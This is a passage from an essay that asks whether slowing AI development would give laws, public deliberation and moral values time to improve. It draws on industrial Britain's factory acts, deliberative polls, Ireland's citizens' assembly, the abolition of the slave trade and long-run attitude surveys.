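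The dates in the table suggest that a short slowdown would give existing laws time to take effect. If models would otherwise reach critical levels at the start of 2027, the New York and Illinois laws would be brand new, and neither the Illinois audits nor Europe's high-risk duties would have begun. Two more years, the most Amodei hopes to gain, would bring all of them into force without another vote. This may be the most dependable institutional benefit of a modest slowdown, although legislators could still postpone or weaken the duties.

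Slowing AI development would do less for the quality of surviving futures than for safety. These laws mainly show how fast institutions can work. They leave most of the questions that matter in the long run to later laws, including whether a digital mind can be property and who may claim the resources of other planets.

### What happened in industrial Britain

British industrialisation is an older, completed case of institutions falling behind technology. In *Engels' pause*, Robert Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. Over the next sixty years, real wages rose by 123%, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90%.

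Allen argues that wages stagnated for two generations and then recovered because of changes in the demand for capital and its supply. New machines raised the demand for capital, so profits rose, and the owners reinvested them. After the middle of the nineteenth century, there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to grow along with output. Wages could have recovered in this way without any legal reform. Allen suggests that even the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846, may have been incidental.

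Other economic historians doubt that the pause was as deep as Allen thought. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) used newer figures for national output and found a much smaller gap between the growth of output per worker and the growth of real wages. From 1770 to 1820, output per worker rose by about 16% and the buying power of wages by about 12%. The gap widened after that but had nearly closed by 1850. Labour's share of national income rose slightly in Crafts's data, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, but fell to 44% in Allen's.

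Part of the disagreement comes from how Allen and Crafts adjust wages for prices. Allen divided wages by the cost of living, which shows what workers could buy. Crafts wanted to calculate labour's share, so he divided them by the average price of everything the country produced. The two measures diverged because British manufactures such as cotton cloth were getting cheaper. Crafts's method is right for labour's share, but the cost of living matters more for workers' welfare.

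Other estimates of wage growth are higher still. Gregory Clark estimates that real earnings grew 46.5% from 1780 to 1840, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%. Neither Allen nor Crafts considers Clark's figures an improvement on the older ones. The evidence still favours slow wage growth, but it no longer strongly supports the claim that machines made owners rich at the workers' expense for sixty years.

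The dispute matters less for the history of the law, where the dates are clear. Inventors patented the water frame and the improved steam engine in 1769. In 1784 doctors investigated an outbreak of fever among workers at a cotton mill near Manchester, many of them children. Parliament passed its first factory law 18 years later, in 1802. It limited the hours of apprentices in textile mills, but left enforcement to local magistrates and had little effect. An act of 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills, again without paid inspectors. The Factory Act of 1833 created a national inspectorate of four men, 64 years after the patents.

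Reform then sped up. Parliament extended the rules to women in 1844 and set a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in 1847. Mill owners got around the limit with staggered shifts, but Parliament closed most of that loophole within three years, in 1850. Getting from an unenforced law to real inspectors had taken 31 years. The inspectors sent regular reports to the government, so officials could see what owners were doing. This suggests that a small agency with the right to inspect AI companies could be more useful than a detailed rule about what those companies may build, if a government sets the agency up early.

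Workers gained political power more slowly. Parliament gave the vote to many middle-class men in 1832, to many working men in the towns in 1867 and to many in the countryside in 1884. Women gained it on equal terms with men in 1928. The ten-hour limit came two decades before most of the workers it protected, or their husbands and fathers, could vote.

British industrialisation was slow by modern standards. Crafts estimates that output per worker grew by a little under 0.4% a year in the 60 years after 1770. Parliament had decades to act and did very little for most of them. The slow pace gave reformers time to organise and win, but the law did not keep up, and two generations of children worked in the mills in the meantime.

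### Time or visible harm

Another explanation that fits the British dates is that Parliament acted when it could no longer ignore the harm. The 1833 act followed two official inquiries into child labour, which published testimony about beatings and crippled limbs. Children had been suffering for decades, so time alone can't explain why reform came then. But the inquiries also depended on campaigners, newspapers and a reformed Parliament, all of which took years to develop.

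Europe's recent changes to the AI Act support the same conclusion. The regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. People could see these images and knew who the victims were, and the European Union said the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for a ban. The ban applies from December 2026, a year before the first of the postponed duties, which lawmakers had designed mostly in anticipation of harm.

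Legislatures sometimes act before any harm occurs. California passed SB 53 to prevent catastrophes that had never happened, and New York and Illinois copied it. So far, though, such laws have mostly required developers to publish plans and report accidents. No legislature has yet put a strict limit on the most capable systems before they had done visible damage, and a crisis might make such a limit politically possible when years of calm would not.

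If institutions mostly respond to visible harm, extra years help to the extent that problems become visible while people can still fix them. Waiting for visible harm would work well for discrimination in hiring or for an agent that breaks into a hospital's records, but badly for two of the issues that could eliminate most of the future's value. Digital minds might suffer without anyone knowing, especially if their owners trained them to report that they were content. A company that claimed another planet's resources might become too powerful for any court to take them back. On these issues, people would have to use the extra time to think ahead, which the factory reformers rarely had to do.

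### Learning by exposure

Some people oppose a slowdown because they think institutions learn about a technology mainly through experience with it. OpenAI has long given this as a reason to release its systems early and often. A judge learns what an AI agent can do when a case about one comes to court, and a teacher learns about cheating with AI when students hand in their essays. On this view, a society that keeps AI out of use for ten years will learn little about it in that time.

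The reply is that learning from exposure takes time, because someone has to study what went wrong, propose a remedy, try it and see whether it works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that institutions usually learn by trial and error over human lifetimes, which would be too slow in an accelerated decade. If one round of this learning takes L years and a stage of AI development lasts T years, then T/L rounds fit into that stage. If a new generation of models arrives every year and a round takes two years, the remedy comes out two generations late. If each generation lasts four years, people can try a remedy, see it fail and try another before the next generation arrives.

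Both arguments can be right, because the first is against keeping AI from the public and the second is for slower growth in what AI can do. A government could slow the development of new capabilities and leave people free to use existing systems, as it would under Westover and Sheffield's proposed cap on computing power. Holding back releases while developing at full speed would create both problems. Outsiders would be learning from old systems while companies used much stronger ones in private.

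Institutions also learn less from each additional year with the same AI. Ten years with the AI of 2026 would teach courts a great deal about who is liable when an agent causes damage. They would learn much less about a system that outperforms every human expert, and some of their lessons would probably be wrong. Institutions would therefore learn better from five two-year stages than from a ten-year halt followed by a sprint to superintelligence, because each stage would reveal new problems and leave time to correct them at least once.

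Institutions can learn about a system from incident reports and from outside evaluators with access to it, before millions of people depend on it. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began inside OpenAI's own test environment, so a later product launch would not have prevented it or hidden it from the company. Legislators elsewhere learned about it because OpenAI disclosed it. If these channels work well, slower deployment reduces learning less than the objection assumes.

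### Laws that expire

Learning helps little if early laws are too hard to change. One remedy is to give them an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson proposed this in a 1789 letter to James Madison, arguing that no generation has the right to bind the next. He calculated from tables of death rates that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in a little under 19 years, so he wanted every constitution and law to expire after 19 years.

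In Forethought's essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse after perhaps 20 years unless legislators renew them. He thinks this suits questions that nobody yet understands well enough to settle, including what rights AI systems should have, how people may use resources in space, and who should govern a national or international project to build human-level AI.

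His example is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members founded it in 1964 under "interim agreements". They began negotiating permanent terms five years later, and those took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped bring in countries that might have refused to accept permanent American dominance. The same approach could make an early agreement on AI easier to reach, since a government gives up less by signing for five years than by signing forever.

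Legislators sometimes renew a temporary law without seriously reconsidering it. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set sixteen of the act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A temporary arrangement can also strengthen the people who will later decide whether to renew it. If a law protects people from a powerful industry, an expiry date favours the industry, which only has to block renewal. A safer design would keep the old protection in force until legislators agree on a replacement, while requiring them to vote by a fixed date.

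The length of the term is harder to choose when technology is accelerating. A 20-year term could cover the whole transition to superintelligence, so the first renewal would come long after it mattered. MacAskill therefore suggests measuring the term in computation performed instead of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power available for running AI grows roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a law set to expire after 20 years' worth of computation at today's level would lapse in a little over three years.

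The EU needed just over three years to take the AI Act from proposal to adoption, so its legislators would have to start rewriting such a law almost as soon as they had passed it. If a slowdown reduced growth in computing power to 1.5-fold a year, the same law would last about five and a half years. Legislators would then have more than two years to see how it worked before they had to start on the next one.

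## Whether the public would deliberate and be heard

Amodei's remark about public deliberation rests on two claims that can fail separately. The first is that people would use a slower transition to form considered views, meaning views they would still hold after hearing the facts and the other side's best arguments. The second is that those views would influence what governments and companies do. For example, companies could ignore the conclusions of a good public debate, or a government could act on opinions that voters had picked up from an advertisement.

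### Why participation might improve the future

Public participation raises the quality of surviving futures only if it leads to better decisions or makes good ones last longer. The usual argument for it is that anyone who has to live with a decision should have a say in it, which could be true even if participation made decisions worse.

Public deliberation could improve surviving futures by bringing in interests that the people in charge don't know about. In a two-year transition, a few thousand engineers, executives and officials would make most of the choices, and hardly any of them have worked in a care home or depended on a village water supply.

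Large groups can also correct individual errors. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, a majority is much more reliable than any one voter. If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two options, the majority chooses it about 84% of the time. With 1,001 voters, the chance is above 99.9%. Real voters read the same newspapers and copy their friends, so the benefit is smaller.

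Participation also affects whether the losers accept the result. If one company or country announces who owns the resources of space, everyone else has a reason to overturn the decision when they can. People who had a fair hearing are more likely to accept a decision they dislike. Acceptance only helps the future if the settlement is good, because a bad settlement that everybody accepts may last just as long.

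John Stuart Mill hoped that taking part in public decisions would change people, as he believed serving as jurors and parish officers taught them to weigh interests other than their own. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) describes his view and contrasts it with that of "realists" such as Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that the will of the people was largely a product of party loyalty and manipulation. If the realists are right, advertisers and politicians would also have fifteen years of slower AI development in which to manipulate voters.

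### People without a vote

Condorcet's result reverses when the average voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of the 101 voters has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. Voters are most likely to be this unreliable when a decision harms those who have no vote, such as future people, animals and possibly conscious AIs. If digital minds provide cheap labour, nearly every human voter gains from treating them as property, so the voters would all err in the same direction.

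Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* offers a partial answer to worries about exclusion. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected this while keeping the constitutions. But women could organise, publish and march, and it still took them generations to win the vote. Animals and people not yet born can't campaign for themselves, and digital minds trained to seem content won't complain. If early decisions about these groups become locked in, later generations may be unable to correct them.

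The objection is weaker than it looks, because the alternative to public deliberation is usually a decision by fewer people. Animals and AIs have no vote in a company's boardroom either, and the directors may profit more from digital labour than the public does. In an open debate, someone can at least speak for them. An assembly could reserve time or even seats for these advocates, although their arguments would still have to outweigh the other participants' interests.

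### America in One Room

The best evidence that ordinary people can form considered views comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, then bring the participants together. They read briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked, talk in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree. They then answer the survey questions again. A control group answers the questions without deliberating.

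For America in One Room, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for four days in September 2019 to discuss 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Democrats and Republicans started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) report in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that the two groups moved significantly closer together on 20 of these. Republican support for the strictest immigration proposals fell by as much as 40 percentage points, as did Democratic support for the most ambitious redistribution plans. Opinion hardly changed in a control group of 844 others.

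Fishkin's team combined the answers to those 26 questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' averages show how quickly most of the movement faded:

| Issue | Before | After the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
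| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| All five | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About two thirds of the overall shift had disappeared by July 2020, and the rest was no longer distinguishable from the change in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because the purpose of such a poll is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh.

The two groups differed far more in how they intended to vote at the next election. In October 2020, a year after the weekend, 59.5% of the participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The participants were also following the campaign more closely and knew more about politics in general. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation had made the participants more interested in politics, and that this interest outlasted the opinions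 they had formed over the weekend.

There is some doubt about the size of the voting effect. The control group was about a third of a point more conservative at the start and somewhat more likely to be Republican. A shift remains after statistical adjustment for such differences, mostly among people with middling views. Even so, a single weekend seldom changes votes that much, and one experiment is weak evidence of such a large effect. Fishkin describes a later, larger experiment in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, which used automated moderators and again followed participants for a year, up to the midterm elections.

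America in One Room had no official standing, and no legislature had promised to act on its results. It supports the claim that people can deliberate well, but has little bearing on whether anyone would listen to them.

### Deliberation about AI

Researchers have used the same method for AI several times. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes an early forum on chatbots, held for the technology company Meta, with 1,545 participants in four countries and 1,108 controls. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care. The control groups had 273 and 67 members. The margin of error on a simple percentage from 52 people is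 about 14 points, so the Colorado group could reveal only large changes of opinion.

A month later, 503 people in the United States and India met online to discuss AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. Six companies took part in the project, including Meta and Microsoft. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* gives the findings without percentages. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but became open to medical and financial ones with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Executives from Meta and the AI company Cohere praised the exercise in the announcement, but neither promised to change a product because of it.

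These polls show that a few hundred strangers can discuss AI sensibly and reach conditional judgments, which ordinary surveys rarely capture. But the polls covered hiring software, chatbots and shopping agents. A company can easily add an approval button when participants ask for one. Nobody yet knows how it would respond if a representative sample told it to stop training larger models.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Yale political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang want to put that larger question to the public. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They believe rival companies and countries would prefer a shared slowdown if each could trust the others to keep to it. Outside evaluators could check what the companies do, but rivals also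 need a witness they all find credible, and Landemore and Tang hope the assembly could be one. Its power would then depend entirely on its reputation, and a new assembly wouldn't have one yet.

### Ireland, from assembly to referendum

Ireland is the clearest example of deliberation that led to a change in the law. The Eighth Amendment to its constitution, adopted in 1983, gave the unborn a right to life and made almost all abortion illegal. In July 2016 parliament voted to set up a Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly chosen people and a chairperson. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026) reports that the assembly met on twelve weekends, five of them about abortion. Between November 2016 and April 2017 its members heard 25 experts and reviewed 300 submissions from the public, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*.

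64% of the members voted for abortion without restrictions on the reasons. A committee of both houses of parliament studied the assembly's report and in December 2017 recommended a referendum. The committee wanted to delete the amendment, while the assembly wanted to replace it with a clause that let parliament legislate. The government's bill followed the assembly, as the Hansard Society's *Bridging representative and direct democracy* explains. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved the change, 22 months after parliament had created the assembly. A law allowing abortion on request up to twelve weeks followed in December.

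Support for abortion was nearly three times as high in the Irish citizens' assembly as in a May 2017 newspaper poll, which found only 23% in favour, but this difference doesn't measure the effect of deliberation. Involve's *Citizens' Assembly behind Irish abortion referendum* notes that the poll asked about legal abortion in all circumstances, which is more than the referendum offered. The assembly and the poll also questioned different people. The political scientist David Farrell told The Irish Times that the assembly's real service was to show politicians how liberal the public had already become. On this account, the members revealed a change that had taken decades and gave nervous legislators the courage to act on it.

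The public could follow much of the debate, because the organisers streamed the experts' talks and published the submissions. An assembly can't guarantee that voters will agree with its proposals. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two amendments on family and care, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting against them respectively. An assembly on gender equality had asked for changes of this kind, but the government had altered the wording.

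The Irish abortion debate also concerned a party that could not take part. People who believe that a fetus has the moral standing of a child think the majority wronged an outsider in the referendum, while supporters of repeal think the country finally took women's interests seriously. The assembly heard both sides at length but could not establish which was right. An assembly on the rights of digital minds would face the same difficulty.

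Above all, the Irish assembly's report fed into a formal decision process. Parliament had ordered the report, a committee had to consider it, and the constitution could change only by popular vote. There is no such process for decisions about how fast to train new AI models. Official requests for written comments are a poor substitute. When Australia, Colombia and the United States invited the public to comment on AI risks, less than 1% of the population replied in each country. A slowdown doesn't create a better process by itself, but it gives a legislature time to create one.

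### "Strong public buy-in"

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence, the most prominent attempt to make public consent a requirement. Its single sentence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have signed since.

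The Statement requires public buy-in even if every scientist agrees that superintelligence would be safe. The requirement therefore concerns what kind of future people want, which makes the Statement one of the few calls for delay that aren't based only on survival.

The Statement's organisers believe the public has not consented to superintelligence. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, cites their poll, in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. What would count as consent is much less clear, because the Statement doesn't define it. A majority of Americans might approve while most Indians object. "Strong" support could mean 55% or 80%. People might accept superintelligence under a treaty that shares the proceeds, but reject it if one company keeps them.

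More polling would not settle this. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, enough to measure national opinion very precisely, but a precise measurement doesn't mean that people have thought their opinions through. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that an index of American attitudes to AI, based on more than 7,300 adults' responses to six statements, stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026. That score suggests the public is wary but doesn't show which terms it would accept. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) similarly argues that polls on AI regulation give only broad indications of what people might think of a particular proposal.

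A credible test would probably need a specific plan, a threshold fixed in advance, and agreement between an informed sample and a wider vote. Ireland had all three for abortion. Anyone relying on the May 2017 poll would have concluded that buy-in was missing, but two thirds of voters gave it a year later. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) offers a framework for the related question of how democratically an organisation makes decisions about AI. The framework would help to distinguish a binding vote from a consultation that a company may ignore. No such test exists for the whole world, and governments that don't hold free elections are unlikely to agree to one.

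### What developers expect and what the public expects

People can't consent to a technology that they don't expect to exist. In August 2026, Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the responding staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by then, but only 5% of American workers expect the same for their own jobs.

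The two groups have similar views of what AI can do today. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to take over more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and that this link is about equally strong in both groups. So the disagreement is mainly about how fast AI will improve. The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) reports that when the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median implied American growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for employees.

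The staff may be wrong. They chose to work at an AI company, many of them own part of it, and their work is unusually well suited to AI. But they see new models before anyone else, and their forecasts guide what the company builds. If they are right, most Americans will start to think about very powerful AI only when it is about to arrive. People who expect modest improvements have little reason to spend a weekend discussing questions such as who should own other planets.

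A slowdown would give the public time to notice what is coming, but it would also make the public's forecasts of slow progress more accurate. If development slowed enough that no AI made a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, many people would reasonably conclude that the developers had exaggerated, and lose interest. Governments that wanted a public debate would then have to start one themselves.

### Months and years

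A deliberative poll takes a few days once the organisers have prepared it. The Irish members needed five weekends over about five months for a single question, which is longer than the twelve weeks Häggström estimated for Anthropic's waits between models. Amodei hopes for at most two extra years. The whole Irish process, from parliament's resolution to the referendum, would just fit into that time if it began on the first day and nothing went wrong.

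*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recommends assemblies for slow judgments about values and acceptable risk, but not for urgent technical incidents. In a rapid intelligence explosion, even a question about values might need an answer within weeks. A government could choose and brief the members in advance so that they could meet at short notice.

Reaching the wider public takes much longer. Giving 1% of American adults, about 2.7 million people, a weekend like the one in Dallas would take a little over two years, with fifty events of 500 people every weekend. AI tools could put one question to hundreds of millions of people within a week, but thinking it over would take people much longer than answering it. Since most of the Dallas participants' new opinions had faded within ten months, a country that deliberated at the start of a ten-year slowdown would have to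 deliberate again before the important decisions.

Some kinds of public opinion form only over many years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the focus on randomly chosen assemblies and gives more weight to enduring publics, groups that shape collective behaviour over a long time. Churches, trade unions and campaign groups, for example, can keep up pressure on a government for decades, which 99 strangers who disperse after their last meeting cannot. Five weekends were enough for Ireland's assembly to deliberate on abortion partly because such groups had been arguing about it since before the 1983 amendment. Hardly any voter has yet heard a serious argument about whether an owner may switch off a digital mind, so an assembly on that question in 2027 would begin without the 33 years of public argument that preceded the Irish one.

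## Whether more time leads to better values

A well-run citizens' assembly of free Englishmen in 1700 would probably have approved of the slave trade. Even after hearing the best arguments on both sides, few of its members would have given up the profits for the sake of Africans. Good procedures can't make up for bad values, but extra years before superintelligence would help if they brought moral progress, meaning an improvement in a society's values or conduct.

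### The long reflection

Toby Ord proposes the most ambitious plan for using the time in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reduce the risk of destroying itself to a very low level, then work out what the best future would be, and only then start creating it. Ord calls the middle stage the long reflection. Its aim is a final answer, according to passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022). People would look for the true answers to moral questions or, if there are none, for the answer that everyone would reach after ideal reflection. Ord accepts that some disputes may never end. In that case he would settle for the best compromise, and he mentions dividing the galaxies between the remaining views.

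Ord guesses that this would take centuries or more. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects longer estimates, including tens of thousands of years from Hilary Greaves and her Oxford colleagues and perhaps a million from MacAskill in 2018. The case for waiting that long is that settling the galaxy would be very hard to undo and could have effects for billions of years. At Ord's rate for the loss from receding galaxies, 10,000 years of reflection would reduce the future by one part in 500,000.

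In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill imagines that in the meantime many societies would try out different ways of life, with fairly free migration between them, so that where people moved would give some evidence of which societies were better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by people in power, and would stop any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest. He also thinks it would be worth waiting many centuries before spreading to other stars.

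Neither book made it entirely clear whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligence. In an early interview, MacAskill had pictured people reflecting with vastly more intelligence than they have now, which suggests that superintelligence would already exist. Ord clarified his position in 2026, in the comments on Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He had meant the long reflection to come first, and thought MacAskill had too, because nobody has to risk building superintelligence. People could instead develop narrower, safer tools, such as software that proves theorems. They would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until they could be sure the risk was low or unavoidable. Ord complains that critics such as Robin Hanson attack a ban on all new technology, which neither he nor MacAskill proposed.

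On this reading, a slowdown of AI could be the start of a long reflection, although ten years is only 1% of a thousand.

The case for waiting draws on history. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog post in favour of waiting, asks what earlier societies would have done with the stars. A few hundred years ago they might have taken slavery with them, and sixty years ago segregation. People in 2026 probably have similar errors left. But this argument assumes that values will keep improving, and it gives little indication of how quickly.

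Critics have also asked who would do the reflecting. The blog post *Reading List Preview* compares the long reflection to the Renaissance, which a small number of artists and scholars carried out without asking anyone else. People who had spent centuries refining their views might have little sympathy for those who hadn't. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Crooked Timber, 2023) argues that MacAskill has no theory of how to deal with people who seriously and permanently disagree with him, and overlooks the risk of a backlash from them.

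In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, the hosts raised a similar worry, and Ord agreed that today's politics falls far short of what he has in mind. He hoped for a quiet period in which nobody would fight over the ideal future because nobody could yet bring it about. A ten-year slowdown wouldn't offer that, because if everyone knew that superintelligence was due in 2040, companies, churches and governments would start fighting over the ideal future straight away.

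### The Long Self-Correction

Wei Dai thinks the phrase "long reflection" misdescribes the problem because it suggests that people mainly lack time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, posted in July 2026, he describes the flaws he wants people to fix first and warns that they may not succeed.

Several of the flaws Dai lists concern thinking. All the main moral theories have serious problems, and people are bad at philosophy and at planning far ahead, and don't realise how bad they are. His example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder said he was getting rich to do good, and who went to prison for fraud. People are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship and arguments that merely sound clever. They also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it.

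Dai also lists flaws in people's motives. He describes human morality as partly a status game, in which careful thought about ethics or strategy usually earns no status. He also says people badly want things that only a few can have, such as power and rank, but rarely mention this when they discuss the future. The last flaw he lists is that people don't notice how deep the problem goes, so they put too much faith in partial solutions, such as making sure the right people win the race to build AI.

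If Dai is right, such people might think for a thousand years and only produce more elaborate excuses for what they already wanted. He is hopeful mainly because humans have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, though he finds the reasons mysterious. He wants to preserve the conditions that allowed this progress and to give nobody the power to end it.

Ord replied that he endorses both ideas and sees them as parts of the same thing. He too thinks progress came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and he would be wary of replacing it with a formal procedure that might get stuck. He would add scientific knowledge to Dai's list of needs, since people have to learn what is physically possible before they choose. He wasn't fully convinced, though, and said he wasn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy,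 which doesn't specify whom they are being compared with.

They still disagree about the order. Ord wants to deal with the current dangers first and then think things through. Dai believes that humanity will be secure only after it has largely corrected its flaws, because until then people might wander into a dead end or stop too early out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai's view is more discouraging for a ten-year slowdown, because he chose the flaws on his list for seeming hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence, and an ordinary decade would probably leave nearly all of them in place.

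Readers of the post disputed some of the flaws. One argued that most people wouldn't do anything without the pursuit of status, so a society that cured itself of it might achieve very little. The same reader thought the real obstacle was coordination between governments, a political problem that more reflection wouldn't solve.

Another reader doubted that reflection leads to any particular set of values. What someone would conclude after long thought is only a stand-in for what they really value, and pursuing it to the limit can lead far from those values. The outcome also depends on accidents. Someone who reads Western philosophy first will take in Eastern philosophy differently from someone who read the Eastern first, and the two may end up disagreeing fiercely even though they followed the same method.

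This reader compared reflection to factorising a number with more than 600 digits. Someone might compute honestly for a century, find the factors 2 and 7, and wrongly conclude that the remaining factor is prime. A critic replied that a number has the same factors however people look for them. If values come from people's own attitudes, there may be no correct answer apart from the one their reflection produces.

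The reader who doubted reflection advised people not to push any set of values too far, and to begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. This advice supports a slower transition even if nobody's values improve, because people can reverse small steps.

### How the slave trade ended

Ord bases his optimism on about three thousand years of moral improvement. The abolition of slavery is the most famous example. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown has studied why Britain's campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier.

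A lack of insight doesn't explain the delay. As Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, almost every moral and religious tradition had described slavery as against nature in some way, and eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the slave trade were often horrified but then went on with their lives. Nearly everyone in the British Empire except the slaves benefited from slavery, and nobody powerful had a reason to bring it up.

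The American Revolution changed that. American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade and the British blamed American planters, so politicians could use slavery against each other. After losing the war, many Britons also longed to feel that their country was virtuous, according to the publisher's account of Brown's *Moral Capital*. The Quakers, who organised much of the campaign, had first given up owning slaves to show what it meant to be a Quaker. Campaigners founded their abolition society in 1787, when the trade was flourishing, and Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807. After 1815 Britain used its diplomats and its navy to force other countries to abolish the trade too.

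Brown has made both a stronger and a weaker claim about the role of chance. On 80,000 Hours, he called these changes "very unlikely", though he stressed that nobody can prove or disprove this. He knew of no slaveholding society that had simply decided to stop. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says only that abolition was not a natural result of modernisation, and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. The weaker claim is easier to defend. Brown also says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure. But Haiti's slaves freed themselves in a revolution that began in 1791, and Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, before the British campaign started.

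The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview gives another reason to think that abolition depended on chance, which is that a persistent effort to ban slavery got going "only a single time in history". The thousands of years without such a movement are good evidence that one doesn't arise reliably. The absence of a second movement after 1787 is much weaker evidence, because the first soon spread around the world and left little for an independent one to do.

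If moral progress depends on such accidents, the length of a slowdown matters a great deal. Suppose a society has a 2% chance per decade of starting a movement that corrects a particular injustice. The movement would probably not start during a ten-year slowdown, but the chance of it starting within a thousand years is about 87%. The same calculation applies to harmful movements, so a long wait leads to better values only if people hold on to good changes more firmly than bad ones.

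Brown's history also suggests that more thinking may not be what is needed. The slave trade continued for centuries after people could see that it was wrong, and ended when enough of them had other reasons to act.

### How fast attitudes change

Surveys can show how far attitudes move over decades. In 1937, 33% of Americans told the polling company Gallup that they would vote for a qualified woman as president, and 93% said so in 2020. Willingness to vote for a Black candidate rose from 38% in 1958 to 96% in 2020. Approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, one of the largest changes Gallup has recorded.

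These increases average about 7, 9 and 14 percentage points per decade. At that pace, a ten-year slowdown could turn a close vote on a moral question into a comfortable majority, but it wouldn't bring a fringe opinion to a majority. Part of the change comes from younger people replacing older ones. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so after ten years roughly one adult in seven would have reached adulthood during the slowdown.

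The change isn't always steady or complete. According to Gallup, support for same-sex marriage among Republicans reached 55% in 2021 but had fallen to 41% by 2025. People also tell pollsters what they think is respectable. In 2008, the political scientist Matthew Streb and his colleagues published a test that avoided this problem. They gave people a list of statements and asked only how many made them angry or upset. Half of the respondents got an extra statement about a woman serving as president. The difference between the two groups' average counts implied that the idea upset about 26% of Americans, though almost everyone said in ordinary polls that they would vote for a woman.

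The trend extends beyond the United States. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey's finding that as countries industrialise and then move to knowledge-based work, people tend to put less weight on tradition and more on self-expression. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago.

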